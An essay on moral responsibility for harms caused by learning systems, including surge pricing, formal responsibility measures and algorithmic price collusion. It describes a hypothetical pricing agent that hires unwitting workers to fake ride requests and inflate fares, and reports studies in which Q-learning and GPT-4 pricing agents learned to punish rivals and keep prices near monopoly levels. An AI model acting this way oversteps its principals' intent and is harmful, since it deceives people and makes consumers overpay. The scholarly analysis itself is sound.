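A more philosophical objection is that blaming people for deployment makes blame depend on luck. Suppose two platforms in different cities launch the same learning system after the same careless testing. One city floods and its residents pay $48 fares to get out, while the other stays dry. The managers made the same decision, so it seems unfair to blame only those in the flooded city. But if we blame them all equally, the $48 fares add nothing to anyone's blame. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It also arises without machines,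 as when one drunk driver kills a child and another gets home safely, but a learning system puts more chance events between the decision and the harm.

The objection is much weaker if we separate blame from the duty to repair harm. Both sets of managers are equally to blame for careless testing, but only the platform in the flooded city overcharged riders and must repay them. Some people find this unsatisfying because the blame looks too small when a modest fault leads to great harm. But as Bhargava and Velasquez argued about companies, a bad outcome does not create an amount of blame that somebody must bear.

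How careless a decision was also depends on what people knew at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes a programmer who, as an experiment, released a computer worm (a program that copies itself). It spread much faster than he expected. Worms were then relatively new, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but today nobody would accept his excuse. Similarly, the first platform whose system singles out dialysis patients may have an excuse that the tenth will not, at least if the first tells others what happened.

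### AI agents that hire people

Philosophers are still revising the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". AI agents have also created new forms of the problem.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses AI agents that act through people. An agent with access to a credit card and an account on a site such as Fiverr or Upwork can hire workers for physical jobs. Another site, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. In February 2026 an agent used it to look for someone to deliver a cold Pepsi to its user at a door in Barcelona.

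In one of Krook's scenarios, a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it, with the help of workers who don't know they are contributing to a crime. The user and the workers have no criminal intent, and the law does not regard an AI agent as capable of it. Krook concludes that it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible.

Something similar could happen at the platform. Suppose its managers give a pricing agent a budget and tell it to increase revenue. The agent pays fifty people to request cars near a station and then cancel, telling them that they are testing the app. The false demand pushes up everyone's fares. The workers are innocent if they reasonably believed the story, and the managers neither intended nor foresaw the trick.

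The managers are still to blame, because moral blame does not require intent. They gave software money and the freedom to hire people, with no rule about what it could hire them to do. They could have seen that this was dangerous without imagining this particular trick. Many crimes require intent or a similar state of mind, so it can happen that nobody is criminally liable even though somebody is morally to blame. Krook would fill this legal gap partly with strict liability for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge, and with separate duties for developers. He finds holding the agent itself responsible unsatisfying, mainly for practical reasons.

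Krook also considers teams of agents, which make responsibility more diffuse. Suppose one company supplies an agent that forecasts demand, a second supplies one that recruits people to test apps, and a third supplies one that sets fares. Each company has tested its own agent carefully, and each agent stays within its instructions, but together they produce the same false shortage. This comes closer to Matthias's gap than the $48 fare does, because no one was careless and no single company could have seen the whole scheme. The companies would have this excuse only until they learned of the problem. If they can't work out what happened because none of them kept records of its agent's actions, they are to blame for that.

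## Methods for dividing responsibility into shares

When the AI agents of three careful companies together fake a shortage of cars, riders overpay even though each company may have done nothing wrong. Luciano Floridi proposes that, by default, each company in such a case bears the whole responsibility. Other writers calculate a separate score or share for each party, or weigh several principles against one another.

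### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, discusses good or bad results that arise from actions that are each morally neutral. Such results are a problem for an ethics that holds people responsible only for what they intend. If Alice intends one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a third, it doesn't follow that either of them intended the third, so on this view nobody is responsible for it. Floridi instead starts by asking whether the result leaves those it affects worse off.

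His procedure is modelled on the training of neural networks, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments in the connections that produced it:

1. Identify the bad outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, whatever it intended.
4. Correct the outcome, for example through laws, codes of conduct or incentives.
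5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The agents can be people, groups or programs, as long as they can interact, regulate their own actions to some extent and learn. If they all know in advance that each will be fully responsible, they may restrain one another and prevent the harm.

The third step resembles strict liability, a legal rule about who pays for harm that often applies to keepers of animals and makers of defective products. But Floridi is concerned with moral responsibility, which may or may not lead to a legal penalty, and his main aim is to prevent the next harm. He assigns responsibility to each agent in the network rather than to the network as a whole.

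Floridi uses two Dutch Supreme Court cases as illustrations. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists fully responsible when a third joined a pair, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others on a river where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move. Floridi therefore treats full responsibility as a default that particular agents can escape, for instance by showing that they were not involved. He would also allow degrees of responsibility, depending on how easily each agent could have avoided the result.

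One objection is that it is unfair to hold people fully responsible for something they never intended. Floridi accepts that this is unfair in tragic cases, where a person may be responsible for a harm she could not have prevented. In other cases, he thinks public notice at least partly makes up for the missing intention, because people know the rule before they act, as Dutch cyclists do.

The first reply concedes the objection. The second works only for people who can act on the notice. A cyclist can brake, but Floridi admits that a young employee can't oppose a boss's bad plan as easily as a successful executive can. His proposal is easier to accept as a rule about repair than about blame. Each of the three companies might reasonably owe riders a refund for a shortage it could not have foreseen, but it would be wrong to resent them for the shortage.

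The surge fare raises a different problem. The rider's request and the driver's acceptance helped cause the $48 charge, so by default both are as responsible as the managers. The reasoning in the boat case would excuse them, because neither could change the fare. But then the shares would depend mostly on control, one of the ordinary conditions for responsibility, and little on the default.

Floridi also worries that his rule would make people too cautious. If grazing one cow on a common pasture made a farmer fully responsible for ruining it, nobody would use the pasture. Similarly, careful AI companies might leave the market to reckless ones. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, comparable to liability insurance.

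### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Two computer scientists proposed a measure that can distinguish between the parties. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If she wins 11–0, no single vote was, but it would be odd to say that none of the voters helped cause her victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count an action as a cause if it would have been decisive after some change in what the others did. (Their full definition adds conditions to exclude spurious causes.) They then score each cause by how many changes that would take:

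degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's own action decisive. An action that was not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the six supporters scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch before a voter's own vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

Suppose the engineers, the managers and the vendor could each have prevented the $48 fare by capping the surge multiplier, and none of them did. No one else would have had to act differently, so k is 0 and each scores 1. Now suppose that all three managers voted to leave the multiplier uncapped, when two votes would have been enough. Each manager's vote would have been decisive only if one colleague had switched, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

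The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, gives a different result. It treats the parties as acting one at a time, and a party's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that party tips the outcome. Three parties can act in six orders. If the fare requires all three to fail, the last one tips the outcome, and each party is last in two of the six orders. If two votes are enough, the second voter tips it, and each manager is second in two of the six. Each share is therefore 1/3 in both cases.

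| What happened | Degree of responsibility | Total | Shapley value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three parties could have stopped the fare | 1 each | 3 | 1/3 each | 1 |
| Three managers approve it 3–0, and two votes are enough | 1/2 each | 1.5 | 1/3 each | 1 |
| Two managers approve it and one objects | 1 for each of the two | 2 | 1/2 for each of the two | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working on a definition of responsibility that uses the Shapley value, because theirs does not distinguish a 1–0 vote from a 100–99 vote. It gives every winning voter a score of 1 in both, although a voter in the larger election might object that 99 others voted the same way. The Shapley value gives her 1/100 if we divide the result among the hundred winning voters.

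### Why the degrees need not add up to one

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the degree of responsibility always lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability. Each score describes how close one party's action came to being decisive, so giving the vendor a score of 1 leaves the managers' score unchanged.

Blame is shared more like a secret than a pizza, because adding another person does not reduce anyone else's part. If a vendor and a firm's managers could each have capped a fare set by an algorithm, the vendor is no less to blame because the managers could have capped it too.

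Compensation, like a pizza, is a fixed amount to be divided. The rider is owed $28 however many parties are to blame, and if three of them split the refund equally, each pays about $9.33. She may still be able to recover the full amount if one of them can't pay. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But if Billy can't pay, the American doctrine of joint and several liability lets Ned recover the whole $100 from Suzy.

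The last two rows of the table show an odd feature of the measure. If the third manager approves the fare instead of objecting, the other two managers' scores fall from 1 to 1/2, although they did the same thing. A manager who wanted to look less responsible could therefore invite more colleagues to vote yes. She would score 1/6 with eleven managers in favour and 1/501 with 1,001.

Adding people can reduce Shapley shares even when everyone has a veto. Suppose the platform divides its managers' power to cap the fare among five people, any of whom could have used it. There are now seven parties instead of three, and the vendor's share drops from 1/3 to 1/7. The vendor's degree of responsibility stays at 1, which seems right for blame, since its conduct hasn't changed. For dividing a bill, we could avoid the problem by counting the platform as one party, but we have to decide that before using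 the formula.

### Knowledge, intention and size

Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, because it doesn't take into account people's intentions or the alternatives they had. The rider scores 1 on this measure for her $48 fare, since she could have refused it.

To take account of knowledge, they define a person's degree of blame as the average of her degrees of responsibility in the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. When the squad shoots the prisoner, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. That seems low for someone who willingly joins a squad that is certain to kill.

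If a manager who could have capped the fare thought there was a one-in-ten chance of an emergency before the next review, her degree of blame for the emergency fares is 1/10. If weather records she should have read put the chance at eight in ten, her degree of blame is 8/10 relative to what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who doesn't know about a well-documented side effect. They observe that a lawyer would have to persuade the court to judge him by what he should have known. The calculation can't determine whether his ignorance was negligent.

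The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses under two people's garbage, 900 pounds from one and 100 from the other. Many people would hold the one who left 900 pounds more responsible. By Chockler and Halpern's definition, both should score 1, because removing either person's garbage would have kept the porch standing. They say that both score 1/2 and propose giving larger contributions more weight, but the weighted formula also gives 1. Weights make a difference only when someone else's action would also have to change to prevent the outcome. Even then, somebody has to decide on the weights, such as whether writing the surge formula counts for more than running it for a year.

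### Procedures that leave gaps or spread responsibility

Some researchers have used formal methods to study which procedures guarantee that somebody will be responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) thought philosophers had been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves shortfalls in individual responsibility. They later proved in *Voids or Fragmentation* that a large class of procedures without a dictator can rule out such shortfalls only by allowing "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, one manager might be responsible for the size of the multiplier and another for using it during floods.

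Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, she could have prevented it whatever the others did. They apply this to the launch of American Minuteman II missiles. The President must order the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped it. But if the President fails to order a launch after a nuclear attack, nobody is responsible for the lack of a response, because even the President could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

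Their theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see all the earlier moves. Such a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some point one person, not necessarily the same one each time, can settle the matter either way. In one example, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean is always responsible and the committee members never are. This is the right result for the department chair who launders her agency through a committee, but it also makes the chair who honestly wanted a vote responsible.

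Naumov and Tao's test leaves a responsibility gap when three managers approve the fare 3–0 in a secret ballot. It holds none of them responsible, because none could have guaranteed a cap. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them a responsibility of 1/2. It would be strange to excuse three people who all got what they voted for, so Naumov and Tao's test is more useful for identifying who had power than for deciding who was at fault.

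Diffusion, the opposite of a responsibility gap, occurs when two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which people act one after another and can see the earlier moves. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and that if only two people take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start. But an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. In a simplified model of American lawmaking, Congress can pass or kill any bill by itself, but if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for its failure.

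Naumov and Tao regard diffusion as generally undesirable because the parties may blame one another or wait for someone else to act. Floridi instead expects that the more people are responsible for a harm, the more likely one of them is to urge caution. Who is right probably depends on what the parties can see. Each of the three cyclists can see the problem and slow down, but a vendor and a platform that each assume the other is watching the fares are more likely to do nothing.

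*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines whether taking turns can remove a responsibility gap. In its example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If they choose independently and Ann matches neither man, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the men choose first and Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch. If Ann chooses first, both men are responsible.

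Even when people decide in turn, sometimes none of them could have guaranteed a different outcome alone. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, regardless of who decided first. Similarly, in the managers' 3–0 vote, the first two could not have guaranteed a cap by voting against the fare, and the result was settled before the third voted.

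Checking a large procedure for gaps is also difficult. If thirty parties each have two options, a table of all the combinations has more than a billion entries. A logical formula can describe the procedure more compactly, but Jiang and Naumov prove that checking such a formula is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. A regulator therefore can't expect to check every long chain of AI suppliers by computer.

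It is easier to give someone the power to decide. The platform could let a duty manager impose or lift a cap at any hour, much as Thompson would appoint a named overseer. She would also need information. Naumov and Tao describe Bob choosing between two straws in Alice's hand. One choice would win, but he can't know which, so they do not hold him responsible for losing. A duty manager who receives no flood warnings is in the same position.

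Responsibility in this sense can be very different from blame, as a story in Jiang and Naumov shows. The second author's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind smashed into his car. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could no longer have prevented it by braking. By the paper's definition, the uncle was therefore responsible and the lorry driver was not. Few people would agree, partly because the model starts too late to include how closely the lorry was following.

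### Wals's five principles

Blame does not have to be divided, but work does. If everyone has the same duty to prevent the next $48 fare, each may wait for another to start. Wals (2024), in *Responsibility for Platform Problems*, therefore looks for a division of moral labour. Her cases are Airbnb, whose short-term rentals can fill neighbourhoods with tourists at the residents' expense, and Uber, whose drivers bear many of the risks of the business with limited control over their work. She uses five principles for assigning duties, which can also be applied to the surge fare:

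| Principle | Who should act or pay | In the surge case |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Those most likely to succeed | The platform, which can cap fares tonight |
| Corrective | Those who wrongfully contributed | The platform, and the vendor that left the default blank |
| Benefit | Those who gained from the problem, even innocently | The driver, who gained $21, and the platform, which gained $7 |
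| Endowment | Those who can most easily bear the burden | The platform, and perhaps the city |
| Role | Those whose social role includes the duty | The city, if it is in charge of evacuations |

Wals does not rank the principles, because she thinks their importance depends on the case. She asks only that an arrangement be both effective and fair. When the principles conflict, one party can sometimes do the work while another pays for it. Suppose the platform caps the fare at $30, of which the driver gets $22.50, but drivers won't work in a flood for less than $36. The platform could add $13.50 from its own funds. It would lose $6 on the trip after its commission, but the rider would get a car and the burden would fall on the party best able to bear it.

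Some duties can't be passed on this way. Wals points out that paying someone else to apologise defeats the purpose of an apology. The platform could hire a contractor to watch for floods, but the managers would still have to explain their own decision to leave out the cap.

Wals holds Uber and Airbnb responsible for past harms. Platforms often deny responsibility for what their users do on the grounds that they do not control them, but Wals argues that both companies do exercise control over their users' exchanges. She thinks Uber's extensive control over its drivers also gives it a duty to ensure decent work and pay. Passengers, hosts and guests contribute to the problems too, but often have an excuse or a justification.

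In her assessment, the principles can support the same remedy. She expects limits on the number and location of Airbnb rentals to be effective, and the main burden would fall on the company and the hosts who contributed to the problem. A milder remedy would show guests how receptive each neighbourhood is to tourists. It would leave hosts and guests freer but would probably achieve less. For Uber, she favours considering a category of worker between employee and independent contractor, with the company providing basic social security, though other firms might misuse the category to avoid employing people.

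Wals warns that effectiveness and fairness will not always coincide like this, and that some choices between values may be more or less arbitrary. Two people applying her five principles to the surge case would probably agree that the platform should set the cap, but they might disagree about who should pay the driver's missing $13.50. If the platform, the vendor and the city all had to contribute, equal Shapley shares would be $4.50 each. But somebody would first have to decide whether the city should be included, and whether a vendor that left one field blank should pay as much as the company that never filled it in.

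## Can pricing algorithms raise prices without anyone intending it?

Suppose a rival ride-hailing app enters the platform's city, and both companies let learning systems set their fares. On a day with no flood and plenty of drivers, both apps charge $26 for a trip that used to cost $20. An emergency cap would not stop that fare. No manager asked for it, and the two companies have not communicated. This would be tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

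Matthias is right that nobody is responsible for some prices if learning systems can raise prices in ways that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. But the extra $6 results from negligence if somebody could have foreseen it and prevented it at a reasonable cost.

### Two multipliers and a textbook

Software can push prices up without learning anything, as when it raised the price of a textbook on flies to $23 million. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his lab tried to buy the book in 2011. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for well over a million dollars each. Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out both sellers' pricing rules.

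A seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27 per cent a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in just over seven weeks. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much.

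Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if somebody ordered it, so its price had to cover that purchase. Either rule is harmless by itself, and prices rose only because the product of their multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had charged 1.001 times profnath's price, both prices would have drifted slowly down.

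Neither seller could have predicted the price spiral without knowing the other's rule, but both were careless to tie their price only to a rival's without setting a ceiling. They probably harmed only themselves, since few buyers would pay a million dollars for a book that costs $35.54 used.

### Two sellers that learn

Profitable high prices are more worrying, because the seller has little reason to investigate them. In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market where two sellers of similar products each set their price using Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

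A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of the market. It keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. In this experiment, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 scores. The program normally charges the price with the highest score, but early on it mostly picks prices at random, to find out what they earn. After each period it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

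new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α determines how much one result changes the score, and δ is the weight given to future profits. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

For example, suppose that a high price and a slightly lower one both have a score of 6. The high price earns 0.30 and leads back to the same situation, where the best score is 6. Since 0.30 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, its score does not change. The lower price takes customers from the rival and earns 0.40, but the rival then cuts its own price, and the best score in the new situation is only 5.6. Since 0.40 + 0.95 × 5.6 = 5.72, the lower price's score falls to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 5.72, or about 5.96, which is below the high price's score even though the lower price earned more at first.

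Calvano and colleagues compared the sellers' profits with what they would earn at competitive prices and at monopoly prices. At competitive prices, neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. Monopoly prices maximize the sellers' combined profit.

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel. The gain averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs of the main experiment. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random experimentation, and the average gain stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

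The programs might have earned high profits only because they had not learned to undercut each other. To check, the researchers waited until prices had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make and had a competitive price of about 1.47. The other seller typically responded by cutting its price by 13 per cent, to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's long-run profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Economists call such a response a punishment. Nobody had programmed it, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

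Changes to the market weakened the effect but seldom removed it:

| Version of the experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One seller has much lower costs | 71% |
| A competitor enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Programs give future profits little weight (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

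The last figure is close to what competition would produce, because rounding prices to the 15 allowed values alone could create a gain of about 12 per cent. Profit gains were also modest when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a price cut.

The table suggests what developers could have done. They choose whether a program stores rivals' past prices and how much weight it gives to future profits. They could not have found the punishments by reading the code, but they could have by running it, since one simulated session took only a few seconds of computing time. The managers who deploy such a program are less able to notice the punishments, because they see only that profits have gone up.

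### The time it takes and how realistic it is

With average settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. If a seller changed its price every five minutes, that would be about eight years, and few firms would accept partly random prices for that long.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their software in simulations before using it. However, what a program learns with one rival is of limited use with another. When the researchers paired each trained program with a new partner, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. The researchers expected other learning methods to be faster but did not test any.

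Other critics doubt that firms price this way at all. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. Calvano and colleagues admit that little is known about the software firms use, and call their result a proof of concept. It showed that such collusion was possible, which is enough to give a developer reason to test for it, but not that shoppers were already paying higher prices because of it.

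### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in statistical signs of automated pricing at each station. Most of those changes fell around the time the software arrived.

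Owners who expected higher profits anyway might have been more likely to buy the software, so a simple comparison of stations with and without it could mislead. The researchers therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station, because headquarters' decision is less likely to depend on conditions at one location.

Margins, the difference between price and cost, rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28 per cent when both stations in a two-station market had the software, and did not change when only one had it. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that increase would be a little over 2 cents.

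The most informative result is that the software did not raise margins at stations with no competitors. If it raised margins elsewhere simply by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at these stations too, which suggests that it weakened competition.

The study can't show how this happened, because the researchers saw prices but not code. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or somebody may have written a rule to match the prices of the station across the road. Stations may also have coordinated through a shared software supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses collusion among the "spokes", the firms that adopt the same software. Who is responsible depends on which explanation is right. If the programs learned to punish price cuts, nobody might be at fault, but a matching rule is a decision by whoever wrote it.

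Whatever the mechanism, a software supplier was in the best position to notice the effect. A station owner knows his own margins, but a supplier with many customers can compare towns where one station uses its product with towns where all of them do. The researchers made this comparison without knowing who the customers were, so a supplier that did know and never made it would have a poor excuse.

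### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that forbidding programs that punish price cuts would not be enough to stop algorithms from raising prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) presented recent findings of this kind to general readers.

In their model, one seller starts using a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the seller would have earned by always charging the single price that turned out best. Researchers regard this as a sensible way to price in a competitive market. A second seller then arrives and looks for the pricing that earns it the most.

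In a simplified example, two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller picks its price at random, using fixed odds that give it a 0.37/p chance of charging at least p, for any p between 37 cents and $1. The first seller makes the sale 74 per cent of the time if it charges 50 cents and 41 per cent of the time if it charges 90 cents. Either way, it earns 37 cents on average. A tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price just below $1 the most profitable, so the first seller's algorithm settles there. The second seller then undercuts it most of the time and also earns about 37 cents on average. Buyers pay about 74 cents for something that competition would have made almost free.

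Neither seller threatens the other in this example. The second seller's odds stay the same whatever the first seller does, so it cannot use them to punish the first. The first seller's algorithm only searches for the best price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price for any no-regret algorithm, as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by choosing prices at random. The factor they proved is small, but their numerical results put it at about 0.74 or higher. They also found a version in which neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm.

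By contrast, when both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms, prices in the simplest version of the market fall to the competitive level. The survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also describes families of algorithms that provably reach competitive outcomes. So the high prices result from the combination of the two sellers' algorithms, and inspecting only one seller's software would not reveal them.

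This case is the best evidence for a responsibility gap. The first seller may have chosen its algorithm because experts considered it safe, and the second may have used a program that simply searched for revenue. Both could have tested their own software carefully and found nothing wrong. The second seller loses this defence if its managers worked out the odds themselves to keep the rival's price high, because then they intended the result.

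Even if neither seller intended to raise prices, both could see that they were earning far more than their costs. It is less clear that they would have to do anything about it, since we don't normally think a shop must lower its prices just because it could afford to. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes a related dispute over whether to call every such outcome collusion, or some of them one seller's failure to compete.

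### Sellers that run on language models

Language models weaken the objection about training time, because they can set prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, they gave each model its production cost, the prices and its own results for up to 100 past periods, and notes it had written for itself. They instructed it to make the user's long-run profit its top priority, but didn't mention cooperating with the competitor or that the competitor was a computer.

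The researchers compared two endings for the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, which was not new information for the models. Both endings led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's.

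The models' notes included plans for later periods, which suggested a possible reason. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and about 60 per cent of the 221 came from models given the first ending. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

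One remedy that works for Q-learning failed here. Telling the models that early profits were better than later ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 instead of 1.689, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47. The models also wrote more about price wars than before. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the ending that had led to the highest prices, and the average price was still high, at 1.79.

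Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants to price honestly and asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead her to collude. When they asked this in 2024, the answer was no. Several such merchants could all act in good faith and still end up with high prices.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that prices depend heavily on how a firm sets up its model, even in what looks like a responsibility gap. The study used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Most older learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Prices fell to near the competitive level when the models saw only summaries of their own results and, every 25 or 50 periods,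 set the odds of charging each price in a range.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with less similar products. Asking the models for odds instead of a single price had little effect. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each made a large difference, though results varied widely over the five runs of each version. When the models had full histories and could see the rival's prices, at least 96 per cent of their notes discussed how to deal with the rival, compared with at most 6 per cent when they had only summaries and could not see its prices.

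High prices can arise quickly. In one run, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after making a sale and lowered it by one step after failing to. From the third period on, the model matched the program's price. They split the sales, so the program kept raising its price and the model kept matching it. By period 21 both had reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there.

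A firm can therefore lower the risk by limiting what its model sees. This need not be expensive. Against four older learning programs, the language models that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of all the profit over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting their prices. The firm would give up profit only if its rival also used a language model and the two would otherwise have kept prices high, and it has no good claim to that profit.

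But one careful firm can't guarantee low prices. When Bichler and colleagues paired models with different setups, one would sometimes keep its price high while the other charged a little less, and both prices stayed above cost. The careful firm might profit from a high price that its rival's settings had created.

All of these are simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and information. Still, Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

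### Whether firms can still plead ignorance

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on it in 2017, the year many German petrol stations began using pricing software. By 2020, researchers had simulated pricing algorithms that learned to punish rivals, and the first experiments with language models followed in 2024. According to Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

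Many managers may not have heard that pricing algorithms could raise prices without anyone intending it. Spann and colleagues analysed 71 responses to a survey of pricing managers and concluded that managers expected algorithms to increase price competition, not to lead to collusion. That belief may be sincere, but whether it excuses them depends on how much people in their position should have found out.

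Since 2020, a company that sells pricing software has had little excuse for not testing its product against copies of itself and other common programs. If the product uses a language model, the company should also test it with different instructions. A large platform doesn't have to run these tests itself, but it should ask its supplier for the results. A small shopkeeper can hardly be expected to follow the research, and she has done enough if she sets a maximum price and occasionally checks what she is charging. The merchant who asked ChatGPT made an honest attempt, but the supplier's test results would have been a better source than the model's own assurance.

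Now that the findings are published, firms can no longer say they didn't know this can happen, but they may still not know whether it is happening in their own markets. A fare of $26 might reflect higher fuel costs or a shortage of drivers, and the competitive fare depends partly on the rival's costs, which the platform doesn't know. But the platform could go back to its old formula in a few districts for a month and see whether it can fill its cars at $20 and still cover its costs. If it can, and the managers keep the learning system anyway, they have chosen the higher fare.

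The same research can also help people who want high prices. A manager who has read Fish and colleagues knows which ending to her instructions leads to higher prices. If she uses it for that reason, she intends the result, even though her instructions look innocent and she has made no agreement with anyone. Fish and colleagues also worry that language models trained on articles about collusion may become more likely to set collusive prices.

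Most of the evidence therefore supports negligence rather than a responsibility gap. The textbook sellers needed only to set a price limit. Developers of Q-learning programs could have found the punishments by running simulations, and firms that use language models control the instructions and information that affect prices most. The petrol study fits either view until somebody finds out what the software was doing, though the software's suppliers had the data to notice a problem.

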